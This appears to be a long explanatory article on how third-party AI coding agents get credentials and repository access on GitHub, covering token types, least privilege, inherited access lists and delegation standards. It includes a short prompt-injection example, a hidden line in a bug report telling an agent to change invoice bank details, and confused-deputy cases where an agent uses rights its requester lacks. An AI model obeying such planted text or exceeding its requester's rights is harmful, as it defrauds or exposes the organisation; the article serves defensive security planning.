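# Access and permissions for third-party AI coding agents in shared code repositories

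## What are third-party coding agents, and what access do they need?

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that takes a software task in ordinary language, reads the existing code, edits it, runs it and returns a change for someone to accept. A third-party coding agent comes from a vendor that neither owns nor hosts the code. On GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, the main examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which GitHub also calls "partner agents". They work alongside GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that agents of all kinds start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the proposals through which changes usually enter a shared codebase.

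### Repositories and credentials

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. An organisation is a shared account that owns repositories and controls which people and programs may use them, and a large company may group several organisations under one enterprise account. Developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of work, rather than editing the main version of the code directly. They record their edits on the branch as commits and push the commits to the host. They then open a pull request to propose the changes to the repository's maintainers, who can read them line by line and comment. Merging a pull request means accepting it and making its changes part of the main code. Much of this work begins with an issue, a note describing a bug or a wanted feature. In a public repository, strangers can usually write issues too.

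A continuous-integration workflow is a script that the host runs automatically when code changes, usually to build and test the code and sometimes to publish it to users. GitHub's service for running them is called GitHub Actions. A workflow that publishes software needs a password or key for the place it publishes to, and this stored credential is called a secret. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It carries specific rights, such as permission to read one repository or write to another. Some tokens represent a person and others represent an app with its own identity, but anyone who obtains a token can generally use it.

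### Where the agent runs

The language model usually runs in a data centre, regardless of where the rest of the agent runs. The agent's commands can run elsewhere, and where they run largely determines which files and credentials they can reach.

When an agent runs on a developer's machine, the developer (or the employer, if it manages the laptop) controls the computer, and the credentials are the developer's own. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* contrasts the hosted agent with "agent mode" in a code editor, which edits files directly in the local development environment. The machine may hold tokens for every repository the developer can open, as well as files unrelated to the task. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that a manipulated chat in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can expose GitHub tokens and confidential files, or run code without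 the user's explicit consent.

Copilot's command-line tool asks permission before it modifies files or runs commands, according to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents. In October, GitHub (2026) also made local sandboxing generally available. A sandbox restricts the files, network connections and Git credentials that Copilot's commands can reach. Companies can make sandboxing compulsory; otherwise, developers have to turn it on themselves in the Copilot desktop app, where it is off by default (GitHub, 2026). The policies governing hosted agents on GitHub do not apply to local agents in Visual Studio Code, which have their own settings, according to GitHub's documentation on third-party agents. A local agent may also be working while the developer is elsewhere, because GitHub (2026) now lets people direct an agent on their development machine from a phone.

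When an agent runs on the code host's servers, the host controls the machine and issues the credential, while the customer controls the settings. GitHub creates a temporary environment for each cloud agent session and destroys it afterwards, and a firewall restricts outgoing connections. Claude, Codex and Copilot all run on GitHub's shared platform, so a customer who picks Claude there is using another vendor's agent on GitHub's machines.

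When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor controls the machine, copies the code onto it, and holds a credential that the customer has granted. The customer can revoke the credential but cannot inspect the machine, so it relies on the vendor to protect the credential and delete the code when the work ends.

A product can fit more than one of these categories. In June 2026, GitHub launched agent apps, which a customer installs from GitHub's marketplace and an administrator enables. They run on Copilot cloud agent, but GitHub (2026) says an app may connect back to its maker's systems to complete a task, for instance after analysing a customer's product analytics. Data may therefore leave GitHub even though the commands run there.

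### One task, from issue to pull request

Suppose a maintainer assigns Claude an issue reporting that invoices show the wrong date for customers in Australia. GitHub describes how this works mostly for Copilot cloud agent, but applies the same protections and limitations to third-party agents.

Only someone with write access to the repository can start the Copilot cloud agent on a task, according to GitHub's page on the agent's risks. The language model receives the issue and other relevant context as a prompt. The agent can also consult the repository's code and history, its other issues and pull requests, its standing instructions, and Copilot Memory, a store of details that Copilot has worked out about the repository. Copilot's content exclusion setting, which makes Copilot ignore chosen files, does not apply to the cloud agent, so the agent can see and change those files.

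The agent next needs permission to write to the repository, though only to one branch. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes the agent immediately opening a pull request with an empty commit to create its working branch. From GitHub's agents page, a user can instead have Copilot research and edit on a branch first and open the pull request later.

To find the fault, the agent edits files in its temporary environment and runs the project's tests, so it needs permission to execute commands. This permission is broader than it may look, because a test runs whatever code it calls, including libraries written by people outside the organisation, and that code can read anything accessible from the environment.

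The tests may also need a library that the environment lacks, so the agent needs network access to download it. By default, GitHub limits Copilot's internet access to a list of permitted destinations and the hosts it needs to interact with GitHub. The restriction exists because source code could also leave through the same connection.

Before the agent finishes, GitHub scans the new code for vulnerabilities and exposed secrets, and checks newly added libraries against a database of known problems. GitHub extended these checks to Claude and Codex in June (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The agent then writes to the repository again, pushing its commits and updating the pull request description, and asks the maintainer for a review. If the maintainer comments that the fix breaks invoices in New Zealand, the agent reads the comment and repeats the process.

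The agent cannot approve or merge its own work. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either, so if a rule requires a colleague's approval, someone else must still give it. By default, the repository's workflows do not run until someone with write access has looked at the code and allowed them to, although an administrator can remove this requirement.

For the invoice fix, the agent needed read access to one repository, write access to one branch, a disposable machine to run commands on, and access to a few network destinations. It did not need the password to the live billing system or permission to merge.

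### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving an actor only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. If an agent is working on the invoice repository, a token that opens only that repository for an hour comes close. A token that also opens the payroll repository and works for a year violates the principle in both scope and duration, even if nobody misuses it.

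Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its task and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a stranger reporting the invoice bug could add a line, invisible on the web page, asking any AI agent to change the bank details printed on the invoice. The maintainer would see an ordinary bug report and assign it to the agent. GitHub prevents this version of the attack by removing hidden characters and hidden comments before the text reaches the agent. The agent still receives the visible text, because it has to read the report to fix the bug.

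A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. Suppose a contractor may read a company's documentation repository but not its private pricing repository, while the company's agent has a credential for both. In the documentation repository, the contractor asks the agent why a price changed, and the agent answers from the private files. The agent was allowed to read those files, but nothing checked whether the contractor was too. Prompt injection is one way to steer a deputy, but here a plain request was enough, with no stolen password or hidden text. GitHub lets only people with write access start its agent, and other people's comments never reach it. This narrows the gap between the agent's access and that of the people steering it within a single repository, but it would not protect the pricing files if the contractor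 had write access to the documentation repository.

### Enablement scope and session scope

Two limits on an agent's access are often confused. Enablement scope is the set of repositories where the agent may be started. Session scope is what the agent can read, change and contact during one task.

By default, GitHub keeps the scope of a cloud agent session fairly narrow. A session can change only the repository in which it started, work on one branch at a time and open only one pull request, and it stops after 59 minutes at most. It can also read only that repository unless someone configures broader access. Separate settings determine which repositories can use the agent. In a company on a Copilot Business or Enterprise plan, an administrator has to turn on the policy that enables it, and repository owners can then opt out some or all of their repositories.

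Suppose a company enables an agent in all 300 of its repositories. Each session touches only one repository, but over a year the agent could work in any of them, including the one that holds the payment code. Restricting each session limits the damage from one bad task but not the number of repositories where a bad task can happen. Another company might enable the agent in a single repository, then connect it to a customer database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Enablement scope is then as small as it can be, but a single session reaches well beyond the code. An assurance that the agent can push to only one branch therefore covers only session scope, and an administrator still has to decide which repositories to enable the agent in.

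### A second vendor in the same repositories

At its 2025 Universe conference, GitHub announced in *Introducing Agent HQ* that it planned to host other companies' agents. It opened a public preview of Claude and Codex to Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise customers on 4 February 2026, and extended it to Copilot Business and Copilot Pro on 26 February. GitHub now offers third-party agents on all paid Copilot plans. Its launch post, *Pick your agent*, named Google, Cognition and xAI as future suppliers.

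Third-party agents still seem to be in preview. GitHub's documentation described them that way in June 2026, and GitHub does not appear to have announced their general availability since. (The June announcement of general availability was about the security checks.) Related settings are also changing. In August, GitHub (2026) said it would put Copilot cloud agent and Copilot's chat on github.com under one policy, on by default, no earlier than 28 September. A company that opted out would lose both. GitHub did not say how this would affect partner agents.

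Turning on a partner agent is easy. At launch, an individual subscriber chose which repositories agents could access, then switched on Claude, Codex or both. The same list applied to every agent. A company's administrators enable each agent at the enterprise level and again in the organisation. But many of those companies had already opened their repositories to Copilot, and they made that decision about an agent from the firm that hosted their code. Claude and Codex come from different firms, and each acts on GitHub through its own app. If the company with 300 repositories now enables Claude, Claude can start work in all 300, including any whose owners had considered only Copilot.

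## Whose permissions does an agent act with?

An agent needs a credential to do anything in a private repository, and the credential determines whose rights it uses. The agent may act as the developer who started it or as an app with its own identity. Two agents running the same model on the same task can therefore differ widely in what they can do. An agent's effective permissions are what it can do after GitHub combines the credential with the user's rights and the repository's rules.

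### The credentials an agent may hold

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the developer's existing credentials, in which case GitHub treats the agent's actions as the developer's. On a laptop, these credentials are often a signed-in session or an SSH key, a file that proves to GitHub which account is connecting. An SSH key works only for Git operations such as downloading code and pushing commits, while a signed-in session also gives access to the account's settings.

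A developer can instead create a personal access token and give it to the agent, which then acts as that developer. Classic tokens grant access in broad categories called scopes, and the scope for private code covers every private repository the developer can access. Fine-grained tokens cover only chosen repositories belonging to one owner, with a separate setting for each kind of action.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise an app without giving it a password. An OAuth app on GitHub receives a token that represents the person, with scopes about as broad as those of a classic personal access token. A GitHub App, by contrast, has its own identity and a declared list of permissions, and an organisation can install it on some or all of its repositories. The app can use a user access token to act on behalf of a particular person, or an installation token to act as itself.

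Agents that run inside a GitHub Actions workflow can use the GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates for each job. GitHub classes it as an installation token, so it represents an app rather than the person who triggered the workflow.

| Credential | Whose identity it carries | Repositories it reaches | How finely it can be limited | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's login or SSH key | The developer | All that the developer can reach | Hardly at all, though an SSH key covers only Git operations | No fixed date for an SSH key; a login lasts as long as the session |
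| Classic personal access token | The developer | All that the developer can reach | By broad scope, not by repository | On a date the developer picks, or never |
| Fine-grained personal access token | The developer | Chosen repositories of one owner | By repository and by individual permission | On a date the developer picks, up to any maximum the organisation sets |
| OAuth token | The developer, through an app | All that the developer can reach, unless the organisation blocks the app | By broad scope | After eight hours if the app uses expiring tokens, otherwise when someone revokes it |
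| GitHub App user access token | The developer, through an app | Those that both the developer and the app can reach | By the app's permissions and the developer's | After eight hours by default, but the app can renew it |
| GitHub App installation token | The app | Those on which the organisation installed the app, or fewer | By repository and by individual permission | After one hour, but the app can request another |
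| GITHUB_TOKEN | The GitHub Actions app | The workflow's own repository | By individual permission, job by job | When the job ends |

An app can keep its access past the eight-hour limit on user access tokens because it also receives a refresh token. This lasts six months, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. The app can exchange it for a new access token without asking the person to sign in again. For OAuth apps, GitHub (2026) says each exchange produces both a new access token and a new refresh token, so an app in regular use can keep its access for years.

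### Two rules for what a token allows

GitHub applies a different rule to each of a GitHub App's two tokens. The rules can be stated exactly by treating a permission as a repository paired with an action, such as (invoices, write). A is the set of these pairs that the organisation has granted to the app, and U is the set that the user has.

- With a user access token, the app may do A ∩ U, meaning only what is in both sets.
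- With an installation token, the app may do A, whoever triggered it.

According to GitHub's guide to choosing app permissions, GitHub checks what both the person and the app may do when an app presents a user access token, but checks only the app when it presents an installation token. A small exception is that an app can read public material on a user's behalf without any declared permission. Rulesets, which are repository rules such as required reviews, can still block a change that the token permits.

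An app has no permissions in an account that has not installed it. GitHub's page on acting for a user gives the example of an employee who installs an app only on a personal account. The app cannot reach the employer's private repositories, even though the employee can. Authorising an app and installing it are separate steps, and each member of an organisation has to authorise the app before it can act for them.

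Now suppose a contractor called Priya can read the invoices repository but cannot change it, and has no access to payroll. The company has installed a coding agent's app with permission to read and write invoices and to read payroll:

- A = {(invoices, read), (invoices, write), (payroll, read)}
- U = {(invoices, read)}

If the agent uses a user access token for Priya, it gets A ∩ U = {(invoices, read)}. It can explain the invoice code to her but cannot push a change. If it uses an installation token, it gets all of A. Priya can then ask the agent to use the additional permissions, {(invoices, write), (payroll, read)}, to do things GitHub would not let her do herself.

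The first rule also protects users with broad permissions. If the company's owner starts the same agent with a user access token, the agent cannot delete any repository, even though the owner can, because deletion is not in A.

### Why the agent should check who is asking

Suppose the agent starts work whenever someone mentions it in a comment, and always uses an installation token. Priya comments that the tax rate is wrong and asks the agent to change it. The agent edits the file and pushes a branch. GitHub accepts the push because the app has write access and the token is valid. The token doesn't identify Priya as the requester, so only the agent can check whether she has permission to make the change.

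This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The gap between the agent's permissions and the requester's is wider in a public repository, because if the agent answers every comment with an installation token, anyone with a GitHub account can use its write access.

The remedy is for the agent itself to check the permissions of the person who triggered it before acting, and to refuse anything that person could not do directly. GitHub's API allows the agent to look up these permissions. Copilot cloud agent's write-access requirement is a simple version of this check.

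Checking a user's rights in one repository is not always enough. If a developer can write to the invoices repository but has no access to payroll, an agent acting for them has to either check their rights in each repository it touches or request an installation token that covers only invoices. GitHub lets an app request a token with fewer repositories and permissions than the app itself has.

The type of token determines who enforces the limit. With a user access token, GitHub computes the intersection of the user's and the app's permissions on every request, and a bug in the agent cannot widen it. With an installation token, the check on the user's permissions is in the agent's own code, which the vendor wrote. The customer has to trust that check or test it, for instance by having someone with read-only access ask for a change.

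Some tasks, such as a nightly library update, have no user whose permissions can limit the agent's. For these tasks, the agent's own permissions have to be narrow enough to be safe by themselves.

### GitHub's changes to apps and tokens

Until October 2026, an app on GitHub that needed to create repositories had to have the repository administration permission, which also allows deleting and transferring them. On 13 October, GitHub (2026) described a new permission that allows only creation. The app automatically gets access to any repository it creates, so A can still grow without anyone choosing the new repository.

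A second new permission lets an app or a fine-grained personal access token add repositories to an app's installation or remove them. GitHub introduced it so that organisations could automate these changes without using an administrator's powerful token. But the permission applies to any installation in the organisation, so an app or token that holds it for a payroll repository can give another app access to that repository. A coding agent doesn't need this permission to fix code, and granting it lets the agent control which repositories other agents can access.

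The same release allowed repository administrators to add their repositories to an app with organisation-level permissions, which they previously could not do, provided the organisation has already installed the app. As GitHub points out, this gives the app no additional organisation-level access, but it does give the app access to another repository. If the app uses installation tokens, everyone who can trigger it may gain access to that repository. Organisation owners can block this with a setting that GitHub (2025) introduced the previous December to stop repository administrators from installing apps. Before that setting existed, even an outside collaborator with administrator rights on one repository could install an app there, as long as the app requested only repository-level permissions.

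On 23 October, GitHub (2026) made app installation on enterprise accounts generally available, so that companies could replace classic personal access tokens in more of their automation. The new permissions include managing repository policies and rulesets across the enterprise. These permissions make sense for an administrative tool, but giving them to a coding agent would be a mistake, because the agent could then alter the rules meant to constrain it.

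The format of installation tokens changed in October. According to GitHub (2026), they are now about 520 characters long instead of 40, but they still expire after an hour. GitHub advised customers to check any filters that remove tokens from logs, because filters written for the old format may miss the new tokens.

Changes to user tokens have been more gradual. GitHub Apps use expiring user tokens unless the developer turns expiry off. Since October, an app with expiry turned off can request expiring tokens for individual sign-ins, so the developer can test the change before applying it to everyone. OAuth apps got the same option in August.

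On 4 December, GitHub announced that any GitHub App or OAuth app registered from 5 January 2027 will receive only expiring user tokens, as the Japanese news site oaoage's *GitHub* (2026) reported. The registration page will no longer offer the option to turn expiry off. The rule will not force existing apps, including Claude's and Codex's, to change, so a customer connecting an established vendor's app should still ask whether its user tokens expire.

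### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Priya's personal access token identifies only Priya, even when an agent uses it, and an installation token identifies only the app. The 2020 internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) describes a way to identify both.

To start the exchange, the agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token represents Priya, and the actor token represents the agent. The agent also states which system it wants to reach and what access it needs. The server then decides whether this agent may act for Priya. Her token may contain a "may_act" field that names who is allowed to act for her, which the server can use in its decision. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token with Priya in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. The system that receives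 this token can then apply rules about either of them. For example, it could let Priya approve a payment but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her.

The standard calls this delegation. In impersonation, by contrast, the new token names only Priya, and the receiving system cannot detect that an agent is involved. Token exchange supports both, and the actor token is optional, so a vendor can correctly say that its product "supports token exchange" even if the agent will not be identifiable.

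If Priya's agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor and list the first agent inside that entry, which preserves the chain of delegation. The standard requires the receiving system to base its access decisions only on Priya and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only.

RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be limited to rights that both Priya and the agent have. The authorisation server's policy determines which rights the token carries, and a carelessly written policy could give the agent all of Priya's. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to newer work on this problem. This includes Transaction Tokens, a proposal on how to carry authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that it narrows at each step.

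Delegation is harder when the agent belongs to another company. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* uses token exchange in its design for company agents, but notes that the mechanics change when delegation crosses an organisational boundary. A customer's authorisation server would have to recognise the vendor's agent and accept the vendor's proof of its identity.

GitHub's user access tokens already do part of this. GitHub attributes an action taken with one to the user, but marks it with the app's badge and records the token type in its logs.

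### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has begun work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authority, but it has not yet produced a practice guide. The work started in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In the paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly put questions to the industry. They asked how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation. They also asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This last problem applies to a coding agent looking for a bug.

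The paper includes software development and deployment among its possible use cases, but it focuses on agents that a company has more control over and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A vendor's agent that a company has chosen and enabled does not quite fit either category. The results may apply better to an agent that runs in the customer's own environment than to one on the vendor's servers.

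The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorised, but NCCoE still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) The centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet released a draft project description.

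NIST has published more general advice. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Back to the Future* began a series of posts on agent identity in August, and Booth (2026) continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The August post argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It objects to people sharing credentials with agents, and to running agents under a developer's local account, because the agent can then impersonate the developer and use all of the developer's access. The post offers expert judgement informed by public comments and discussions with the industry, but it does not measure how often each arrangement goes wrong.

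### A separate identity, or the developer's?

When customers enable Claude or Codex on GitHub, GitHub issues the credential and so decides whose permissions the agent acts with. Customers make that choice themselves for agents they run on laptops or in their own workflows, and the case for giving those agents a separate identity is strong.

The first reason is accountability. If an agent pushes a harmful change with Priya's SSH key, the company cannot easily tell whether Priya made the change, approved it or knew nothing about it. That is unfair to Priya, and it gives a dishonest employee an excuse.

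Revocation is the second reason. A company that discovers a fault in an app can suspend or uninstall it while its developers keep working. If 40 developers have given the same agent their own credentials, someone has to find and cancel each one, and cancelling an SSH key that a developer shares with the agent also locks out that developer. A dedicated personal access token for each agent would avoid the lockout, but someone would still have to find and cancel every token.

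Anyone who finds exposed tokens can submit them in bulk to a GitHub service that revokes them, as GitHub (2026) described in March. The accepted types include personal access tokens, OAuth tokens, and GitHub Apps' user and refresh tokens, but SSH keys and installation tokens were not listed. An installation token expires within an hour, so its omission matters little, but an exposed SSH key can keep working until someone removes it.

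Setting up a separate identity for an agent takes more effort than creating a personal access token, which a developer can do in a few minutes, often without asking anyone. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) lists the prerequisites for giving an agent its own GitHub App as an organisation administrator to create and install the app and, in production, a secrets manager to store its private key. In return, the team no longer has to replace a personal access token every month.

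That private key is also the main security objection. The agent Aradhyula describes uses the key to sign a request, exchanges the request for a 60-minute installation token, and, for as long as it runs, replaces each token five minutes before it expires. A stolen token works for an hour at most, but a thief with the key can keep making tokens until someone deletes it, because GitHub's app keys do not expire. Those tokens can cover every repository on which the organisation has installed the app. A fine-grained personal access token that covers one repository for a week may be safer, even though it carries a developer's name.

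A separate identity is worth having, but it does not make the agent's access narrow or temporary. For tasks that a person starts, a user access token is usually the best of GitHub's options because it identifies both the app and the person, and GitHub itself prevents the agent from exceeding that person's rights. Its main weakness is the refresh token, which the agent's operator must protect for months.

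An agent that works unattended needs an installation token or a GITHUB_TOKEN, and using the GITHUB_TOKEN avoids the need for a private key. The newsletter Main Branch reports that Copilot's command-line tool can now use the GITHUB_TOKEN when it runs in a workflow. Developers now add one permission to the job instead of creating a personal access token, storing it as a secret and remembering to replace it.

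GitHub is also separating an agent's use of the language model from any individual's account. In October, GitHub (2026) began letting agents built with its Copilot development kit send requests to Copilot under an app's identity, with the organisation paying for the usage. An agent set up this way keeps working when the developer who built it leaves the company, so someone else has to decide when to switch it off.

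## What does a newly enabled agent inherit from the agent already in use?

When a company enables Claude or Codex on GitHub, the agent gets access to "the same repositories that Copilot cloud agent has been enabled in", according to GitHub's guide for organisation owners. The owner flips one switch per vendor under "Partner agents" on the Copilot cloud agent settings page, and does not choose repositories separately. If Copilot can work in 40 repositories, Claude can then start work in the same 40. This is permission inheritance, in which an agent receives access from an existing user, agent or policy without a separate grant.

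The new agent inherits context and rules as well as access to the repositories. When Claude and Codex became available on more Copilot plans in February, GitHub (2026) included Copilot Memory and each repository's instructions and policies in its list of what the agents share. Claude therefore also uses instructions that maintainers wrote with Copilot in mind. The protections that apply during a Copilot session also carry over.

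### Who may use an agent, and where

GitHub uses "enabled" for two things. Enterprise and organisation policies control who may use an agent, but only for people whose Copilot licence comes from the company. A separate repository list controls where the agent may work. To start a session, a person needs access to the agent and write permission in a repository that allows the agent.

Copilot cloud agent is off by default at the enterprise level. The enterprise's owner can turn it on everywhere or for selected organisations, or let each organisation decide. An organisation can change the setting only if the owner has left the decision to it.

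GitHub's *Enable Copilot cloud agent via custom properties* (2026) describes an option, added in April, to enable the agent only in selected organisations. An administrator can pick organisations one by one or by custom properties, which are labels that the enterprise attaches to organisations. GitHub checks the labels only once, when the administrator saves the setting. If a company enables the agent in every organisation labelled "low risk" and one of them later takes over the payment code, removing that organisation's label will not turn the agent off.

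If the enterprise lets organisations decide, the agent is still off by default for members who get their licences from the organisation. An owner has to change the policy to "Enabled", according to GitHub's guide to adding the agent to an organisation.

The repository list has the opposite default. Once the agent is on, people can use it in every repository unless an administrator has opted some out. An organisation's owner can switch from all repositories to selected ones with the "Repository access" control. Since March, owners have also been able to do this by script, using the API described in GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API*, whose title uses the cloud agent's earlier name. The script can make the agent available in all repositories, none or only selected ones, and can add or remove individual entries. A company could use it to remove a repository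 from the list as soon as its own inventory marks the code as sensitive, which would remove Claude's and Codex's access at the same time.

According to GitHub's page on managing access, the cloud agent is enabled by default for subscribers to the personal plans Copilot Pro, Pro+ and Max.

| Setting | Who controls it | Default for Copilot cloud agent | What Claude and Codex need |
|---|---|---|---|
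| Enterprise policy | Enterprise owner | Off | A switch for each agent |
| Organisation policy | Organisation owner, if the enterprise allows it | Off | A switch for each agent |
| Repository list | Organisation owner | All repositories | Nothing, because they use Copilot's list |
| Personal plan | The subscriber | On | A switch for each agent |

Under these defaults, a company has to decide to turn the agent on, but not which repositories it may work in. A cautious company might debate the policy for months and then open every repository on the day it agrees, because it never discussed which ones the agent should be able to access. When it later enables Claude, the existing list of repositories will look like an earlier decision, even if nobody chose it.

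### People with personal plans

People with personal Copilot plans fell outside an enterprise's policies in 2025, and still seem to. As of May 2026, GitHub's enterprise guide warned that Copilot Pro+ users with access to an enterprise's repositories could use the cloud agent there without being restricted by the enterprise's policies. GitHub does not appear to have announced a change since. The warning names only Pro+, but its reasoning applies to any personal plan that includes the agent, because the policies cover only licences the enterprise assigns.

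Suppose a company has set the cloud agent to "Disabled" for all its staff but never changed the repository list, which includes every repository by default. A contractor who pays for Pro+ and has write access to the company's invoices repository can start Copilot there, although the company's own employees cannot.

The company can close this gap in two ways. An organisation's owner can restrict the repository list, which applies to everyone, whoever pays for their plan. An enterprise's owner can instead switch off the cloud agent in every repository the enterprise owns. Regardless of these settings, the agent can't access repositories that belong to managed user accounts, which a company creates and controls for its employees.

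The rules for partner agents are stricter on this point. In April, GitHub (2026) explained that a repository's owner, whether a person or an organisation, must enable Claude or Codex there, in addition to any approval the subscriber needs from an administrator. The contractor's own subscription is therefore not enough to use Claude in the invoices repository. But once the company has enabled Claude for its employees, it has given the owner's approval, so the contractor can probably use Claude there too.

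### When GitHub changes a default

Claude and Codex follow Copilot's list, so a change to Copilot's settings can also change what those two agents can reach. GitHub has revised those settings several times, though not always in the same direction.

In November 2025, GitHub (2025) fixed a fault that had let some organisations enable features their enterprise had made no decision about. After the fix, an unconfigured enterprise policy meant "Disabled" for the organisations below it. GitHub did not switch off policies already enabled through the fault, so a company that wants to know where its agents are on should check the current settings rather than assume an unconfigured policy means they are off.

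In September 2026, GitHub announced the opposite default for many features. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) explained that, from 22 October, generally available Copilot features that no administrator had configured would follow a new global policy, which GitHub set to "Enabled". Administrators had 28 days to choose something else, and their existing explicit choices would stand. GitHub has since begun a gradual rollout, according to a notice that accompanies its *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*.

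The new default does not seem to turn on any coding agent by itself. According to Digital Matters, the default covers the features and client programs on one settings page, Copilot's code review policy, and the policy on MCP servers. Its list does not include Copilot cloud agent, and preview features such as Claude and Codex remain opt-in.

The MCP policy still matters for agents, because MCP servers connect them to tools and data outside the repository. GitHub's guides describe third-party MCP servers as off by default, but a company that never configured the policy may now find it on. A Copilot session could then reach more outside tools and data, even though the company's repository list would look the same. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a consultancy's advice to administrators, recommends setting the MCP policy explicitly for this reason. It adds that under "Let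 organizations decide", the default still applies to any organisation that doesn't choose a setting.

Claude and Codex may eventually leave preview, and GitHub has not said whether partner agents would then come under the global default. Digital Matters reports that an administrator's existing choice about a preview feature carries over when the feature becomes generally available. An enterprise that doesn't want either agent can therefore set both to "Disabled" now, and that setting should remain in place.

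GitHub's plan to put the cloud agent and Copilot's chat on github.com under one policy could have a larger effect. GitHub told administrators to review a setting labelled "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)" before 28 September, but does not appear to have confirmed that the combined product has launched. If the policy works as announced, a company that wants to keep the chat will have to accept the agent too, and the repository list will be its main way to keep the agent out of sensitive code. Few companies will have prepared that list with Claude or Codex in mind.

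### What Copilot's settings do not cover

The repository list controls only where people can start an agent on GitHub. If a company removes its payroll repository from the list, a developer with access to that repository can still download it to a laptop and run an agent on it there. For local agents in Visual Studio Code, GitHub refers administrators to the editor's enterprise settings.

GitHub's local sandbox covers part of this gap, because a company can set rules that developers cannot weaken. It works in Copilot's command-line tool and desktop app, and in some Visual Studio Code sessions. The rules limit what a command can access on the machine, but they do not reproduce the organisation's repository list. A developer who runs a vendor's own command-line tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, needs to configure that tool separately.

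Copilot's MCP policy has a similar limit. GitHub runs an MCP server that lets other programs read and change material on GitHub. According to GitHub, the Copilot policy does not control access to this server from outside applications such as Cursor, Windsurf and Claude. Employees might therefore still be using Claude on the company's repositories through the MCP server after an administrator has switched it off under "Partner agents".

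Vendors also offer apps that connect their own services to GitHub. If a company installed a vendor's app before enabling that vendor's partner agent, the vendor now has two separate grants of access. Turning off the partner agent does not uninstall the app, and removing a repository from Copilot's list does not end the app's access to it.

### One list for three agents

In a hypothetical company with 300 repositories, Copilot needs access to 40, Claude to 12 of those 40, and Codex to 5 of the same 40. All three agents share one access list, so the list must include all 40. Claude therefore gets access to 28 repositories it doesn't need, and Codex gets access to 35.

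| Agent | Repositories needed | Not needed, with a list of 40 | Not needed, with the default of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 40 | 0 | 260 |
| Claude | 12 | 28 | 288 |
| Codex | 5 | 35 | 295 |

With the shared list of 40, the company makes 120 grants, counting each agent in each repository as one grant. The work requires only 57, so 63 are unnecessary. With the default list, 843 of 900 are unnecessary. Replacing the default with a selected list, which any organisation can do today, therefore achieves most of the possible improvement. Separate lists for each agent would remove the remaining 63.

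These numbers count the repositories where Claude is enabled, so they overstate the immediate danger. Claude does nothing in the 28 extra repositories until someone starts it there. But anyone with write permission and access to Claude can do so, and the company has no setting that would prevent this without also blocking Copilot. The count also gives every repository equal weight. If 27 of the 28 hold harmless internal tools and the other holds the payment code, nearly all the risk comes from that one repository.

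Agents already in use also gain access to any repository added for a new agent. Suppose the Codex team asks for a 41st repository that neither Copilot nor Claude needs. The owner can only add it to the shared list, which gives all three agents access. If the repository is private, adding it so the team can use Codex by hand may also turn on Copilot's automations, which start the cloud agent unattended, on a schedule or in response to events. According to GitHub, organisations allow automations by default wherever they allow the cloud agent.

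GitHub does not appear to offer a separate list for each agent yet. Its October instructions describe only an on/off switch for each partner agent, and the API announced in March manages the single Copilot list. An owner also can't narrow the partner agent app's access in the usual place, because the app is missing from the organisation's list of installed apps.

A company can get much the same result by splitting its repositories among several organisations, since each organisation has its own switches for Claude and Codex. If Codex's 5 repositories are all among Claude's 12, three organisations are enough:

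- 5 repositories with all three agents
- 7 repositories with Copilot and Claude
- 28 repositories with Copilot only

Each agent can then access only the repositories it needs. If Claude's and Codex's needs overlap only partly, the company needs a fourth organisation, for repositories that Codex uses and Claude does not. Every additional partner agent can double the number of organisations, so this approach soon becomes impractical. Moving a repository is also disruptive, because teams and shared secrets belong to an organisation and the company would have to recreate them. Splitting makes most sense for a company that already keeps its sensitive code in a separate organisation. It can leave Claude and Codex disabled in that organisation and accept some unnecessary access elsewhere.

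An easier alternative is for the company to take the payment repository off the shared list, which removes it from all three agents, and do without Copilot there. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much Copilot contributes to that repository, but the change takes a few clicks and also applies to contractors with personal plans.

### Composite identity and separate apps

GitLab, a rival code host, allows an agent's request only if both the agent and the person who started the task have permission to make it. The agent has a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. When somebody starts a task, GitLab gives the agent a composite identity that links the service account to that person. GitLab has used this design with Amazon Q, an agent from another vendor.

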